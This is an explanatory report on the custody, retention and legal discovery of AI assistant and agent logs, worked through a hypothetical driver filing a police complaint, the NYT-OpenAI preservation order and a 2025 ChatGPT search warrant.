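# Who controls AI agent logs when users want them as evidence against authorities

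## What an AI agent records and who holds the copies

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude keep records of what people type, say and show to them. An AI agent is an AI system that also uses tools such as a browser, email or files to carry out tasks, so its record is longer and includes each action and its result. The interaction log is the stored record of prompts, replies, tool actions, screenshots, audio and timestamps. The provider, the company that runs the AI service, usually stores this log on its own computers.

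Such a log can cover an encounter with a police officer or a benefits office, and a user who believes an official acted wrongly may want it as evidence. Scholars call the recording of authorities by the people subject to them sousveillance, from the French *sous*, "below". The familiar tool is a phone camera, and the video normally stays on the phone of whoever filmed it. By contrast, a user often has only part of an AI log, even though it contains their own words.

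Every case about an AI agent's log raises the questions of who holds the log, who decides when to destroy it, and who can compel or refuse its release. A custodian is anyone who holds a copy and can produce, withhold or destroy it, and a single log can have several custodians.

### A police stop and a complaint

Suppose a driver in the United States is talking to ChatGPT on the way home. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, the assistant works in CarPlay, Apple's system for running phone apps on a car's dashboard screen, and a conversation can continue while the phone is locked. An officer pulls the car over while the conversation is still open, so the microphone picks up the officer, the driver and a passenger in the back seat. When the conversation ends, a transcript appears in the driver's chat history.

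That evening she asks an agent to file a complaint with the police department. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser that runs on a separate computer in the cloud, can fill in website forms, and pauses for the user's approval before steps that are hard to reverse. The agent finds the complaint form, enters an account of the stop taken from the transcript, and submits it once she approves. She then sets up a standing task that has the agent add an entry to a running file each time the department replies by email. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* explains that incoming Gmail messages can start such a task.

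All of these features were already available to paying subscribers in late 2026. The department's website is probably the part most likely to fail, because some sites block automated browsers. If this one did, she would have to file the form herself.

The passenger is a bystander, a person who appears in a record but neither made it nor is its subject. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) asks users to get permission before recording people in a live voice chat, but nobody in the car had much chance to ask for it.

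### The layers of the log

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what an investigator would need after an agent causes harm. Its activity log includes the inputs and outputs of every component: the language model, the filters around it, and the scaffolding, which is the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools. For the driver, with the audio and memory features of consumer products added, the log looks roughly like this.

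| Layer | In the driver's case | What she normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Her questions, the answers, the instruction to complain | Nearly all, in the chat history |
| Audio and transcript | Sound from the stop and the text made from it | The transcript |
| Tool calls and results | The words entered in each box of the form, the pages the website sent back | Progress messages and a summary |
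| Screenshots | Images of the form and the confirmation page | Some of them |
| Reasoning text | The model's working on which form to use and what to put in it | A summary at most |
| Saved memory | A note that she has a complaint pending | The entries, through her settings |
| Timestamps, identifiers, location | When each step happened, on which account, roughly where | Very little |
| Safety flags | Scores from automated checks for misuse | Usually nothing |

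The transcript may be inaccurate. OpenAI warns that voice transcripts "are not verbatim records" and that errors are more likely with overlapping speech, background noise or fast conversation. A roadside stop tends to have all three. OpenAI also designed its live voice mode mainly for one person talking to ChatGPT, and the assistant may respond when people are speaking to each other. A transcript of the stop could omit an officer's order or show ChatGPT interrupting it. The audio recording would settle most disputes about wording, but OpenAI keeps clips from this mode for only 30 days.

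Other features handle audio differently, so whether a recording survives can depend on which one the driver used. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record* describes a meeting tool that can tell speakers apart, as the driver needs, but it runs only on Macs and OpenAI deletes the audio after transcription. For dictated messages, OpenAI's *Voice Dictation* says the company keeps the recording for as long as the chat stays in the user's history. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, deletes the recording once it has the text, according to its *What personal data is collected when using dictation*.

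Tool calls and their results are probably the most reliable record of how the agent filed the complaint. A tool call is an instruction from the model to another piece of software, for example to open a page or enter text in a box, and the result is what the software returns. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a log format for coding agents in which each event has its own identifier and a time recorded to the second. The call and its result are separate events that share a second identifier, so a reader can match them. For the complaint, such a log would contain the exact text entered in the form, the time it was entered, and the page that came back. If the department later denied receiving anything, those two entries would be stronger evidence than the agent's message that the complaint was filed.

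Screenshots taken by an AI agent could serve as evidence, but they may be incomplete. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an earlier browsing agent, since withdrawn, that worked by taking screenshots of its browser window. These stayed in the conversation until the user deleted it. The agent took no screenshots while the user controlled the browser, for instance to enter a password. If a user took over to correct the last page of a form, that page would be missing from the screenshots.

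Memory and location records are less precise evidence. Google says it collects the chat summaries and "personalised insights" that Gemini generates, but a summary of the stop is a paraphrase, possibly of a faulty transcript. According to its notice, Google also collects the user's general area, which it takes from the device, the IP address, or a home or work address on the account. That may place the driver in the right part of town, but not at a particular junction unless the app also had permission to use her precise location.

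She can't see all the text the model receives. Providers give their models a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes with every conversation. Anthropic's *Nachrichten einer Remote-Sitzung abrufen*, a German page for software developers, mentions in passing that Claude's apps also attach some notes to a user's message without displaying them. If the department's lawyers argue that the assistant coached her, the visible chat won't show everything the model was working from. Reasoning text might help, although Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

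Safety flags are the records users have the least access to. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps a chat for up to two years if automated systems flag it as breaking the usage rules, and keeps the associated safety scores for up to seven. A driver's account of a violent arrest might conceivably be flagged, and the driver would have no obvious way to find out.

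It is debatable how much of this the driver should be able to see, since a complete trace can expose other people's data and a provider's trade secrets. At present, users are at a disadvantage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37 of them, and a way for an affected person to contest an action was clearly visible in one. The sample included only public documents, chosen for their technical detail, so the count doesn't measure what companies do in private. The paper also points out that a person disputing an action, as the driver is, may be unable to get the full trace she needs, and that the summary she does get may omit the decisive step.

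### Where the copies sit

The driver's own devices hold little of the log. The photograph of her traffic ticket stays on her phone, and the apps may store small items such as chat titles. Even if she runs the agent on her own computer, OpenAI may store messages and task context in the cloud.

The provider has the fullest version, including most of the layers that she cannot see.

An employer may also have a copy. If a delivery driver uses her firm's Claude account, her managers may be able to retrieve the session. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that business customers could pull prompts, responses and tool activity from these two agent products, together with the worker's verified identity, email address and timestamps. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* states that this copy omits the model's reasoning, the system prompt and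 images. By default it also cuts off long tool inputs and results at 10,000 bytes, a few pages of text. For sessions on a worker's own machine, the transcript covers only what was sent to Claude and what Claude returned.

Some employers have much less. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a lesson for companies setting up Claude, separates this content record from audit logs, which list who did what and when but don't include prompts or replies. It also warns that some records begin only when the company switches recording on, and that nobody can fill in the earlier period afterwards. A firm with only audit logs might be able to show that the driver was using the system that afternoon, but not what she said.

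The outside services that the agent used also hold copies. The police department has the driver's complaint as it arrived, and her email company has the replies. Google states that third-party services handle what they receive through Gemini under their own privacy policies, and here those third parties include the department she is complaining about.

The ticket photograph shows how much the copies can differ even if nobody has tampered with them. Her phone has the original file, the provider has the uploaded image, and her employer's transcript has a placeholder or nothing. The department has whatever its website accepted.

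A valid digital signature shows that a known signer produced the record and that nobody has altered it since, according to Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog and are proposing their own signed format. They acknowledge that a signature does not establish that the record is complete or true, and does not stop anyone from deleting it.

### Who can destroy a copy

Each custodian has its own retention period before it deletes a record, and its own exceptions. If the driver deletes her chat, the provider normally erases its copy after a delay, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep it. In 2025, for example, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted.

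She controls only some of these records. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* says that deleting a chat in the Mac app leaves any attached file on the computer. If she disconnects her Gmail account from ChatGPT, emails the agent has already used stay in the conversation, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. When a worker deletes a conversation in Claude's add-ins for Microsoft and Google office software, Anthropic still lists the session for the employer until the retention period ends. The department keeps its records for as long as public-records law and its own schedule require.

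The other danger is that a copy disappears while she still needs it. She may not think about the audio until the department answers her complaint, and by then 30 days may well have passed. An employer can also delete older conversations by shortening its retention period, without considering her case.

### Who can demand a copy

A subpoena is a legal demand for records, used by prosecutors and by lawyers in civil lawsuits. It usually doesn't require a judge to find probable cause, meaning solid factual grounds to expect evidence of a crime. A warrant is a judge's authorisation to search or seize, and in the United States it does require probable cause. A preservation request is a government demand that a provider keep existing data while officials seek a subpoena or warrant. Under federal law it lasts 90 days, and the government can renew it for another 90. The driver has no equivalent power.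 Her lawyer can ask the provider in writing to save the audio, but a company that is not a party to her lawsuit usually has no duty to do so until it receives a subpoena or court order.

Legal protection depends on the kind of data as well as the kind of demand. Content data is what someone said or produced, such as the transcript and the complaint. Non-content data is account information such as a name, an email address or payment records. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law, limits when communications providers may disclose users' stored data, and it protects content more strongly. Investigators can get basic account details with a subpoena but generally seek a warrant for content. Congress wrote the law with email and rented computer storage in mind, so how it applies to chatbots is open to argument.

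Besides the statute, the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. Under the third-party doctrine, however, information a person hands to a company may lose that protection. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in cases about bank records in 1976 and dialled telephone numbers in 1979, then refused in 2018 to extend it to the detailed location history that phone companies hold. An AI log resembles the 1970s records in that the user gives it to a company voluntarily, but it is closer to the location history in how much it reveals about a person's life. Courts have only begun to decide which comparison should apply.

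None of that helps the driver if she sues, because the city's lawyers can then demand the log from her instead of the provider. Before a civil trial, each side can be required to hand over relevant records that it has or can readily obtain. She cannot simply hand over the ten minutes with the officer and withhold the rest of a relevant conversation. If she had asked ChatGPT an hour earlier whether two beers would show on a breath test, the city could probably obtain that exchange too.

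## OpenAI's retention rules and the 2025 order to keep deleted chats

The driver has a reason to delete the chat before the city's lawyers ask for it, because it includes her question about the two beers. If she does, she also loses her record of the stop, and under OpenAI's ordinary rules she can't get it back. In 2025 a US court suspended those rules, and for more than four months OpenAI had to keep chats that users had deleted, though the users still couldn't read them.

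### How long each copy lasts

Under OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, an ordinary chat stays in the user's account until she deletes it, whether or not she has archived it. When she deletes it, the chat disappears from her history immediately and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. Neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore a deleted chat, even within those 30 days.

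A temporary chat isn't added to the user's history unless the user saves it, and OpenAI warns that users can't reopen an unsaved one from their history after leaving it. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. A driver who chose this mode for privacy would lose access to the chat before OpenAI deleted its copy.

The Gemini rows below give Google's rules as they stood in 2025.

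| Record | How long the company keeps it | Can the user open it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved chat | Until the user deletes it | Yes |
| ChatGPT, deleted chat | Up to 30 days more | No |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days | Not after leaving it, unless saved |
| ChatGPT's withdrawn browsing agent, screenshots | Until deletion, then up to 90 days | Until deletion |
| ChatGPT Enterprise, chat | Until deletion, or the employer's limit (at least 90 days) | Until then |
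| Claude, deleted chat | Up to 30 days more | No |
| Claude Enterprise, chat | Indefinitely, or the employer's limit (at least 30 days) | Until then |
| Gemini, saved chat | 18 months by default | Until then |
| Gemini, temporary chat | Up to 72 hours | Not after leaving it |

According to its *US privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI can keep deleted data for more than 30 days if it has a legal duty to do so, or for fraud or security reasons. If the user allowed training on her chats, OpenAI may also have made a copy, removed her identity from it and separated it from her account before she deleted the original. That copy can remain after the chat is deleted, but it would be hard to identify as hers.

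The retention period for screenshots is less clear. OpenAI allowed itself up to 90 days, three times the normal period, to delete screenshots taken by its earlier browsing agent. It gives no separate figure for the cloud browser that replaced that agent and refers users to their general data settings. DataNorth's *ChatGPT Data Privacy* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that sells AI training, applies the 90 days to the new browser too. That may be right, but the browser's help page doesn't confirm it.

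Anthropic's retention rules are much like OpenAI's. When a user deletes a Claude chat, it disappears from their history immediately, and Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* adds a five-year retention period for chats that the user lets the company train on.

In 2025 Google, unlike OpenAI, automatically deleted Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user had chosen 3 months, 36 months or no limit. The deadline for federal civil-rights suits against US police officers comes from state personal-injury law and is two years in California and three in New York. A Gemini user who kept the default setting could therefore lose a chat months before the deadline to sue. If human reviewers had read a chat, Google kept it for up to three years, detached from the user's account, even if the user had deleted it.

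Deleting a chat doesn't delete everything saved from it. Files that ChatGPT saved separately, in an area called Library, stay there until the user removes them. OpenAI says saved memories can also remain after the chat is deleted, and it may keep logs of deleted memories for another 30 days. OpenAI presents this as a warning to people who want their data gone, but it might help the driver, since the running file of the department's replies could survive the deletion of the chat in which she set it up.

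### Work accounts and apps built on the models

On a work account, the employer usually decides how long OpenAI keeps the data. OpenAI (2026) lists ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare as the products that give business customers this control. OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance*, a lesson for administrators, gives 90 days as the shortest period an Enterprise owner can choose.

Anthropic's minimum retention period is 30 days. As soon as an owner shortens the period, the system schedules everything older for permanent deletion. Deletion can take several days when there is a lot of data, but Anthropic tells owners not to count on that delay if they change their minds.

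A public body that buys one of these accounts for its staff gets the same control. If a benefits officer discusses a claimant's file in ChatGPT Enterprise, the agency decides how long the chat is kept, subject to public-records law.

OpenAI has also changed who controls chats on workplace accounts. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that OpenAI replaced a sentence that let each end user control whether conversations were kept. Under the new wording, workspace administrators control how long data is kept and can view, export and delete users' conversations. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* still says that colleagues don't automatically see the chats of members on its smaller business plan, but it also says these members can't export their own data.

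Many people use OpenAI's models through other companies' products, such as an app or a car's built-in assistant. The developers of these products connect to the models through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data. OpenAI tells developers that it normally keeps logs for up to 30 days to check for abuse, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same period for API inputs and outputs. A developer can also apply for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after processing them. The user then has to ask the developer for a log, and the developer may not have kept one either.

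Zero data retention has exceptions, especially for agents. Several of OpenAI's API features are ineligible, including one called "agents", which stores the state of a task until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also retains images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse, regardless of the customer's agreement. For severe risks, it can make a particular model ineligible for zero retention and keep the content its classifiers flag.

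OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a way to look for misuse across many interactions without giving OpenAI's staff the text. Under the zero-retention version, the content sits on infrastructure the customer controls, and OpenAI receives only a signal about the type of risk. If a user later wanted the record behind such an alert, the business customer, not OpenAI, would have it.

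### Asking OpenAI for a copy

OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes two ways for a user with a personal account to get her chats. She can request an export from the Data controls page of her settings or file a request through the company's Privacy Portal. Either can take up to seven days. An export from settings arrives as a download link that expires after 24 hours, and she has to be signed in to the same account to use it.

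The download is a ZIP file containing the data files and a viewer that opens in a web browser and can search the conversations. The conversations are stored in JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read. In past exports, the JSON file has included a time for each message, which the chat window doesn't normally show. That makes the export better than a screenshot for a dispute about what happened at a roadside and when.

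OpenAI says a data export contains chat history and "other relevant account data". It doesn't say whether that includes an agent's tool calls, screenshots or safety flags. It may not, because OpenAI told business customers that even their compliance logs for the earlier browsing agent would show the conversation but leave out individual agent actions, such as those on its virtual computer. An ordinary user is unlikely to receive more than those customers did. Exports never restore deleted chats. If a conversation is missing, OpenAI asks users to contact support with approximate dates and to say whether it still appears in ChatGPT.

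A user can also lose access to her records when her employer merges her personal workspace into a managed one. Earlier export links may stop working, and she may be unable to request another export from the old workspace. OpenAI advises people to download and check their data before the move. After the move, a user on a Business or Enterprise account has to ask the workspace owner for her data, which is awkward if the record concerns her employer.

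OpenAI may still have a banned user's data after she loses access to it. The US policy allows the company to retain content from a banned account to protect its services against fraud and abuse. She can't use the export button, because it requires her to sign in. The Privacy Portal accepts requests from people who can't sign in, but OpenAI doesn't promise that a banned user will get her chats.

OpenAI rarely refuses outright when users ask to access or delete their data. Its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) gives worldwide figures for 2024, when OpenAI received 1,633,986 access requests and denied 534, or about one in 3,000. It took less than 72 hours on average to respond. It denied deletion requests more often, refusing 12,728 out of 751,976. OpenAI says it may deny a request if, for example, it can't verify the account.

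These numbers are weak evidence of whether people got the records they needed. OpenAI counts a request as completed if it met the request "in whole or in part", and doesn't report the two separately. If a driver asked for her deleted chat and received a ZIP file without it, OpenAI would presumably count her request as completed. The total probably also includes many routine exports from the settings page.

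### Rights of access in Europe and California

In some places the law supports the user's request. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, entitles people to a copy of the personal data that an organisation processes about them. They can also ask why the organisation uses the data, who has received it and how long the organisation plans to keep it. The organisation normally has a month to answer and can take two more months if the request is complicated.

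People can request their data even if they want it as evidence. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German patient who suspected a dentist of poor treatment could have a first copy of the dental records free of charge. The patient did not have to give a reason, even if the aim was to prepare a claim. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A broad reading of "abuse" could let organisations refuse complainants who are collecting evidence.

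Article 15's reach into an agent's log is less certain. Another 2023 judgment involved a Finnish bank's records of which employees had looked at a customer's data. The court held that the customer could learn when and why they had looked, but generally not who they were. By analogy, a timestamp or safety score attached to a user's account looks like personal data about her. But Article 15 also protects the rights of other people, which can include trade secrets, so a provider could black out the passenger's words or withhold the system prompt.

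California's Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a similar right to the specific pieces of personal information a business has collected about them. The business has 45 days to respond, which it can extend to 90. Most other Americans depend on their own state's laws or on the export tools that OpenAI currently chooses to offer for all personal accounts.

Neither law would help much once the company has deleted the data, because a right of access applies only to data the company still has. It doesn't require the company to keep anything in case the user asks.

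### Six months of logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems (Article 19) and deployers, the organisations that use them (Article 26(6)), to keep the systems' logs. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can spot risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale and check how it is working. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise.

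The Act's list of high-risk uses includes certain systems that police use to assess evidence and certain systems that public bodies use to decide on benefits, but talking to ChatGPT during a traffic stop doesn't make it high-risk. If a listed system helped a benefits office reject a claim, the office, which is the body the claimant is complaining about, would have to keep the log for six months.

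The claimant has no direct right to see the log, though she might put together a fair picture of what happened from other sources. Regulators can demand logs from a provider under Article 21. The claimant can ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision under Article 86, or for her own personal data under the GDPR. Someone complaining about a police investigation usually has to use a separate EU directive, which gives police forces wider grounds for refusing.

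The duties haven't started yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as DataNorth sets out. Police and benefits software generally counts as stand-alone. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply, so some of the logs a complainant would want may be years away.

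### The New York Times and the deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor, in December 2023. It accused them of training AI models on its articles without permission and of selling a product that could reproduce those articles. Other publishers brought similar claims, and a federal court in Manhattan combined the cases.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling evidence disputes in the case, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't affect Enterprise or Edu customers. It also didn't affect API customers using zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve.

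Exemption depended on the type of contract, regardless of how sensitive the chat was. A bank analyst who used Enterprise to format a spreadsheet could still have the chat permanently deleted, while someone who asked the free version about a medical problem could not.

OpenAI's own account suggests that the order initially covered European chats, although DataNorth's guide reports that they were also exempt from the beginning. OpenAI's list of exemptions doesn't include Europeans, and its October 2025 update says that it is "no longer" under an obligation to retain conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

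The publishers wanted the logs because ChatGPT's answers could show how often it had reproduced their work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that they accused OpenAI of destroying evidence through automatic deletion. They also suggested that people who had used ChatGPT to access copyrighted articles would be especially likely to delete their chats. Wang found reason to think evidence could disappear and ordered preservation as a precaution.

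OpenAI called the demand "sweeping and unnecessary" and said it was based on speculation. It had promised users to remove deleted chats within 30 days, and said the order forced it to break that promise. It told the court that many of the chats were deeply personal, and warned that storing them for longer would make a data breach more harmful. The company had an obvious interest in limiting the evidence against it, but it was right that almost none of the people affected had anything to do with the lawsuit.

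The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, objected on behalf of those people. It pointed out that nineteen US states and the European Union protect a right to delete personal data, and that ChatGPT's more than 300 million users were sending it over a billion messages a day. EFF accepted that courts often order parties to preserve evidence, but argued that this order covered everyone without a reasonable basis for thinking that deleted chats would yield anything. It called the idea that people delete chats to "cover their tracks" as copyright infringers false. It also feared that people would stop asking about their health or money if they couldn't erase the conversation afterwards.

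The case for keeping deleted chats depends largely on whether they differ from the ones people save. If they don't, the court could learn from a random sample of saved chats how often ChatGPT copies news articles, and OpenAI needn't have kept the rest. If people delete incriminating chats more often, a sample of saved ones would understate how often copying happened. The publishers' theory that people do this was plausible, but they had little evidence for it. A smaller experiment, such as preserving a random fraction of deleted chats for a few weeks, could have tested it. The order instead required OpenAI to indefinitely preserve all deleted chats from everyone it covered.

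District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's appeal in June 2025. OpenAI had to keep newly deleted chats until September 26, 2025, when it returned to purging them within 30 days. It still held a limited set of user data from April to September 2025 because the Times continued to demand it. The set starts before the May order, probably because some chats deleted in April were still within the 30-day period when the order was issued.

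### Twenty million chats for the publishers

While the preservation order was in force, the parties were also arguing over how many logs the publishers' experts could examine. The Decoder reported that the Times wanted 120 million, covering 23 months, to show systematic copying and how it had changed over time. OpenAI offered 20 million, which its expert, the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick, considered a statistically valid sample.

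OpenAI also objected to the work involved. A log could be more than 5,000 words long and contain addresses or passwords. The company had to retrieve the logs from an offline system and remove such private details before anyone could examine them. It expected this to take about 12 weeks for 20 million logs and 36 weeks for 120 million.

The publishers eventually accepted a sample of 20 million chats. OpenAI then wanted to search the sample and produce only the chats relevant to the case, saying that nearly all of the sample was irrelevant. The publishers argued that they needed the whole sample to answer OpenAI's accusation that the Times had manipulated ChatGPT into copying its articles. They said ordinary users' chats, including those OpenAI considered irrelevant, would show how often ChatGPT copied articles when nobody was trying to make it do so.

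Wang sided with the publishers in November 2025, and Stein affirmed the order in January 2026. According to DataNorth, OpenAI had to de-identify the logs, a protective order restricted their use, and only the plaintiffs' lawyers and others with clearance could read them. Stein thought ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people the government had secretly wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. That reasoning is close to the third-party doctrine, although this was a civil dispute over evidence and involved no government search.

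De-identification can remove names, email addresses and phone numbers, but a transcript of a traffic stop might still include the street, the time, the officer's badge number and a detail about the driver's job. Anyone with the police record could match those details to the driver. The restrictions on who may read the sample therefore matter more for privacy than de-identification does.

OpenAI said that it drew the 20 million chats in this sample from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024, which matches the 23 months in The Decoder's report. Those dates conflict with DataNorth's claim that the sample came from the deleted chats preserved in 2025. A chat that someone started and deleted in the summer of 2025 would have been among the preserved chats but not in the sample. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it wouldn't turn the preserved chats over to the Times, the court or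 anyone else "at this time".

By September 2026 the case had reached summary judgment, the stage where a judge can decide claims without a trial. DataNorth expected a ruling in the following months.

### Could users get their own chats back?

OpenAI's public statements describe no way for users to retrieve a deleted chat from the preserved store. OpenAI said that it kept the data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and only to meet legal obligations. Users who wanted an old conversation had to use the ordinary channels, which don't restore deleted chats.

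Users also had little say in court. Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user, asked to join the case in June 2025 because the order affected his privacy, but Wang refused. Hunt wanted his chats erased, but a user who wanted theirs returned would have faced the same difficulty, because the lawsuit was between publishers and technology companies.

A formal access request in California may not produce the preserved chats, even though OpenAI had them. A regulation there excuses a business from searching records if it holds them solely for legal or compliance purposes, does not sell them or use them commercially, and does not keep them in a searchable or reasonably accessible form. The business must also tell the person what kinds of records it left out. The preserved chats seem to meet the first two conditions. Whether they were reasonably accessible is arguable, since OpenAI was describing other logs from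 the same service as an offline system that took months to process.

Europeans would have had a stronger claim, since Article 15 has no general exception for data under a legal hold. Some national laws add one. Germany's lets an organisation refuse if it keeps the data only because the law requires it and disclosure would take disproportionate effort. But OpenAI's duty to keep European conversations had ended by October 2025, so the claim may not have lasted long.

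There were decent reasons to keep users out of the stored chats. A store that staff can search on request is easier to break into, and an impostor could ask for someone else's deleted chats. OpenAI could have partly addressed these concerns by verifying identity, as it does for ordinary exports. The order preserved possible evidence for the publishers but did nothing for users who might have needed the same chats as evidence.

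### The driver's chat, day by day

Suppose the police stop happened on September 8, 2026, and the driver's agent filed the complaint that evening. The dates below are based on OpenAI's rules for personal accounts.

| Date | What happens | What she can still get from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| September 8 | The stop and the complaint | The chat, with its transcript |
| September 20 | She deletes the chat | Separately saved files and memories |
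| October 8 | The audio reaches its 30-day limit | The same |
| October 20 | Last day for OpenAI to purge the chat | The same |
| November 24 | The department rejects her complaint | The same |
| November 25 | She requests an export | The same |
| December 2 | Latest date for the export to arrive | A ZIP file without the chat |
| December 19 | Last day for the screenshots, if the old 90-day rule applies | The same |

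The department says in its letter of November 24 that the officer gave a clear order twice and she ignored it. She remembers only one order, mumbled as a lorry went past, but OpenAI has already purged the transcript and the audio. Until the letter, the dispute had been about the officer's manner, so she had no particular reason to think the exact words mattered.

From September 20 to October 20, she couldn't see the chat, but OpenAI may still have had it. During that month, a police investigator could have used a preservation request to stop OpenAI from deleting it. She had no such power and no lawyer yet. A month is also short for this kind of dispute. California gives people six months just to file the initial claim that most state-law suits against a city require.

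The copies outside OpenAI still exist, and ChatGPT may have kept the saved memory about her complaint and perhaps the running file. None of these contains what the officer said.

Another surviving record could help the city. When someone asks OpenAI to delete personal data, it keeps an audit record of the request to show that it complied. If these records also cover the deletion of single chats, they would date hers to September 20, twelve days after the complaint. People who expect a lawsuit have a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and the city's lawyers would argue that she expected one by then. Under the federal rules, a judge can order steps to repair the harm to the city. The judge can tell the jury to assume the missing chat was unfavorable to her only after finding that she meant to keep it from the city, and the two beers would count against her on that question.

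She could have avoided most of this by requesting an export on September 9, though a court would still have to decide how much to trust a copy she supplied.

If the stop had happened in June 2025, OpenAI would have kept the chat even though she deleted it. OpenAI might still have the chat now, in the historical data that the Times wanted it to hold. Her export still would not have included the chat.

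## Government demands for AI logs and the 2025 ChatGPT warrant

Users can't get a deleted chat back from OpenAI, but a government agent with a warrant may be able to if OpenAI still holds it. In October 2025, a federal court in Maine unsealed a search warrant for a ChatGPT user's records. Brewster (2025), in *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data In First Known Warrant*, called it the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data. Earlier ones may exist under seal.

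The agents worked for Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of the US Department of Homeland Security. They knew some of what the user had typed but not the user's name.

### Two prompts and a spreadsheet

According to heise online's *Precedent*, the agency had been looking since 2019 for the person running at least 15 websites on Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The sites carried child sexual abuse material and had at least 300,000 users. While chatting with an undercover agent, the suspected administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and pasted in some prompts and replies. One prompt asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and another produced a poem in the style of Donald Trump about the song "Y.M.C.A.", but neither was related to the crimes.

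*Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) explains that the warrant was limited to whichever account had entered one specific prompt and received two specific, lengthy replies. A second person's account was very unlikely to match. Investigators used the text of these messages to find the account, and asked for the user's other ChatGPT conversations, the names and addresses linked to the account, and any payment data. OpenAI sent back an Excel spreadsheet whose contents aren't public.

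The agents may not have needed OpenAI's data. The administrator had also told the undercover agent about medical examinations, seven years living in Germany and a father who had served in Afghanistan. Those remarks led investigators to a 36-year-old man who had worked at Ramstein, a US air base in Germany, and prosecutors charged him with conspiracy. Heise online reports that the department didn't ultimately depend on the data, but *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), written for an association of technology companies and civil-society groups, credits the request with helping to solve the case. It is hard to know how much the data added without the spreadsheet.

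The same technique could identify someone who criticises the police. Suppose the driver anonymously posts ChatGPT's summary of her traffic stop on a local forum. The wording is probably unique, so OpenAI could presumably match it to her account. But complaining about an officer isn't a crime, and to get a warrant, an investigator would have to convince a judge that the account probably contained evidence of one.

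The FBI has also used a warrant to get a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pfefferkorn (2026) notes in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that in that case the agents already knew whose account they wanted.

### What officials must give OpenAI

OpenAI's policy for government requests, which took effect on January 1, 2026, sets the following requirements for requests about most users outside Europe (OpenAI, 2026).

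| What US officials want | What OpenAI requires | Must a judge approve it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, email address, payment records | A subpoena, court order or warrant | Usually not for a subpoena |
| Prompts, replies, uploaded files | A warrant or its equivalent | Yes |
| Data needed to prevent death or serious injury | An explanation of the emergency | No |
| Existing data kept from deletion | A preservation request | No |

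A request to OpenAI must name the official serving it, describe the records, give a time period and "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". OpenAI provides only the data specified in the legal document. An official who asks for an emergency disclosure must also explain why there isn't time to get a subpoena or warrant.

Users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland have their accounts with OpenAI's Irish company. Irish authorities need an order authorised by a judge, even for account details. Officials from other countries normally have to use a treaty or another arrangement between governments.

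Other AI companies may require less from police before handing over chats. xAI's policy requires "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". Pfefferkorn points out that this leaves it unclear whether police need a warrant for the chats themselves. OpenAI's stricter rule is partly a business decision, because people disagree about whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots.

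OpenAI promises to tell users about a government demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids this. A court can issue a temporary secrecy order if notice would be likely to lead to harms such as destroyed evidence or threatened witnesses. OpenAI notifies the user once the order expires. It also reserves the right to withhold notice in exceptional circumstances, such as an emergency or when someone else has taken over the account.

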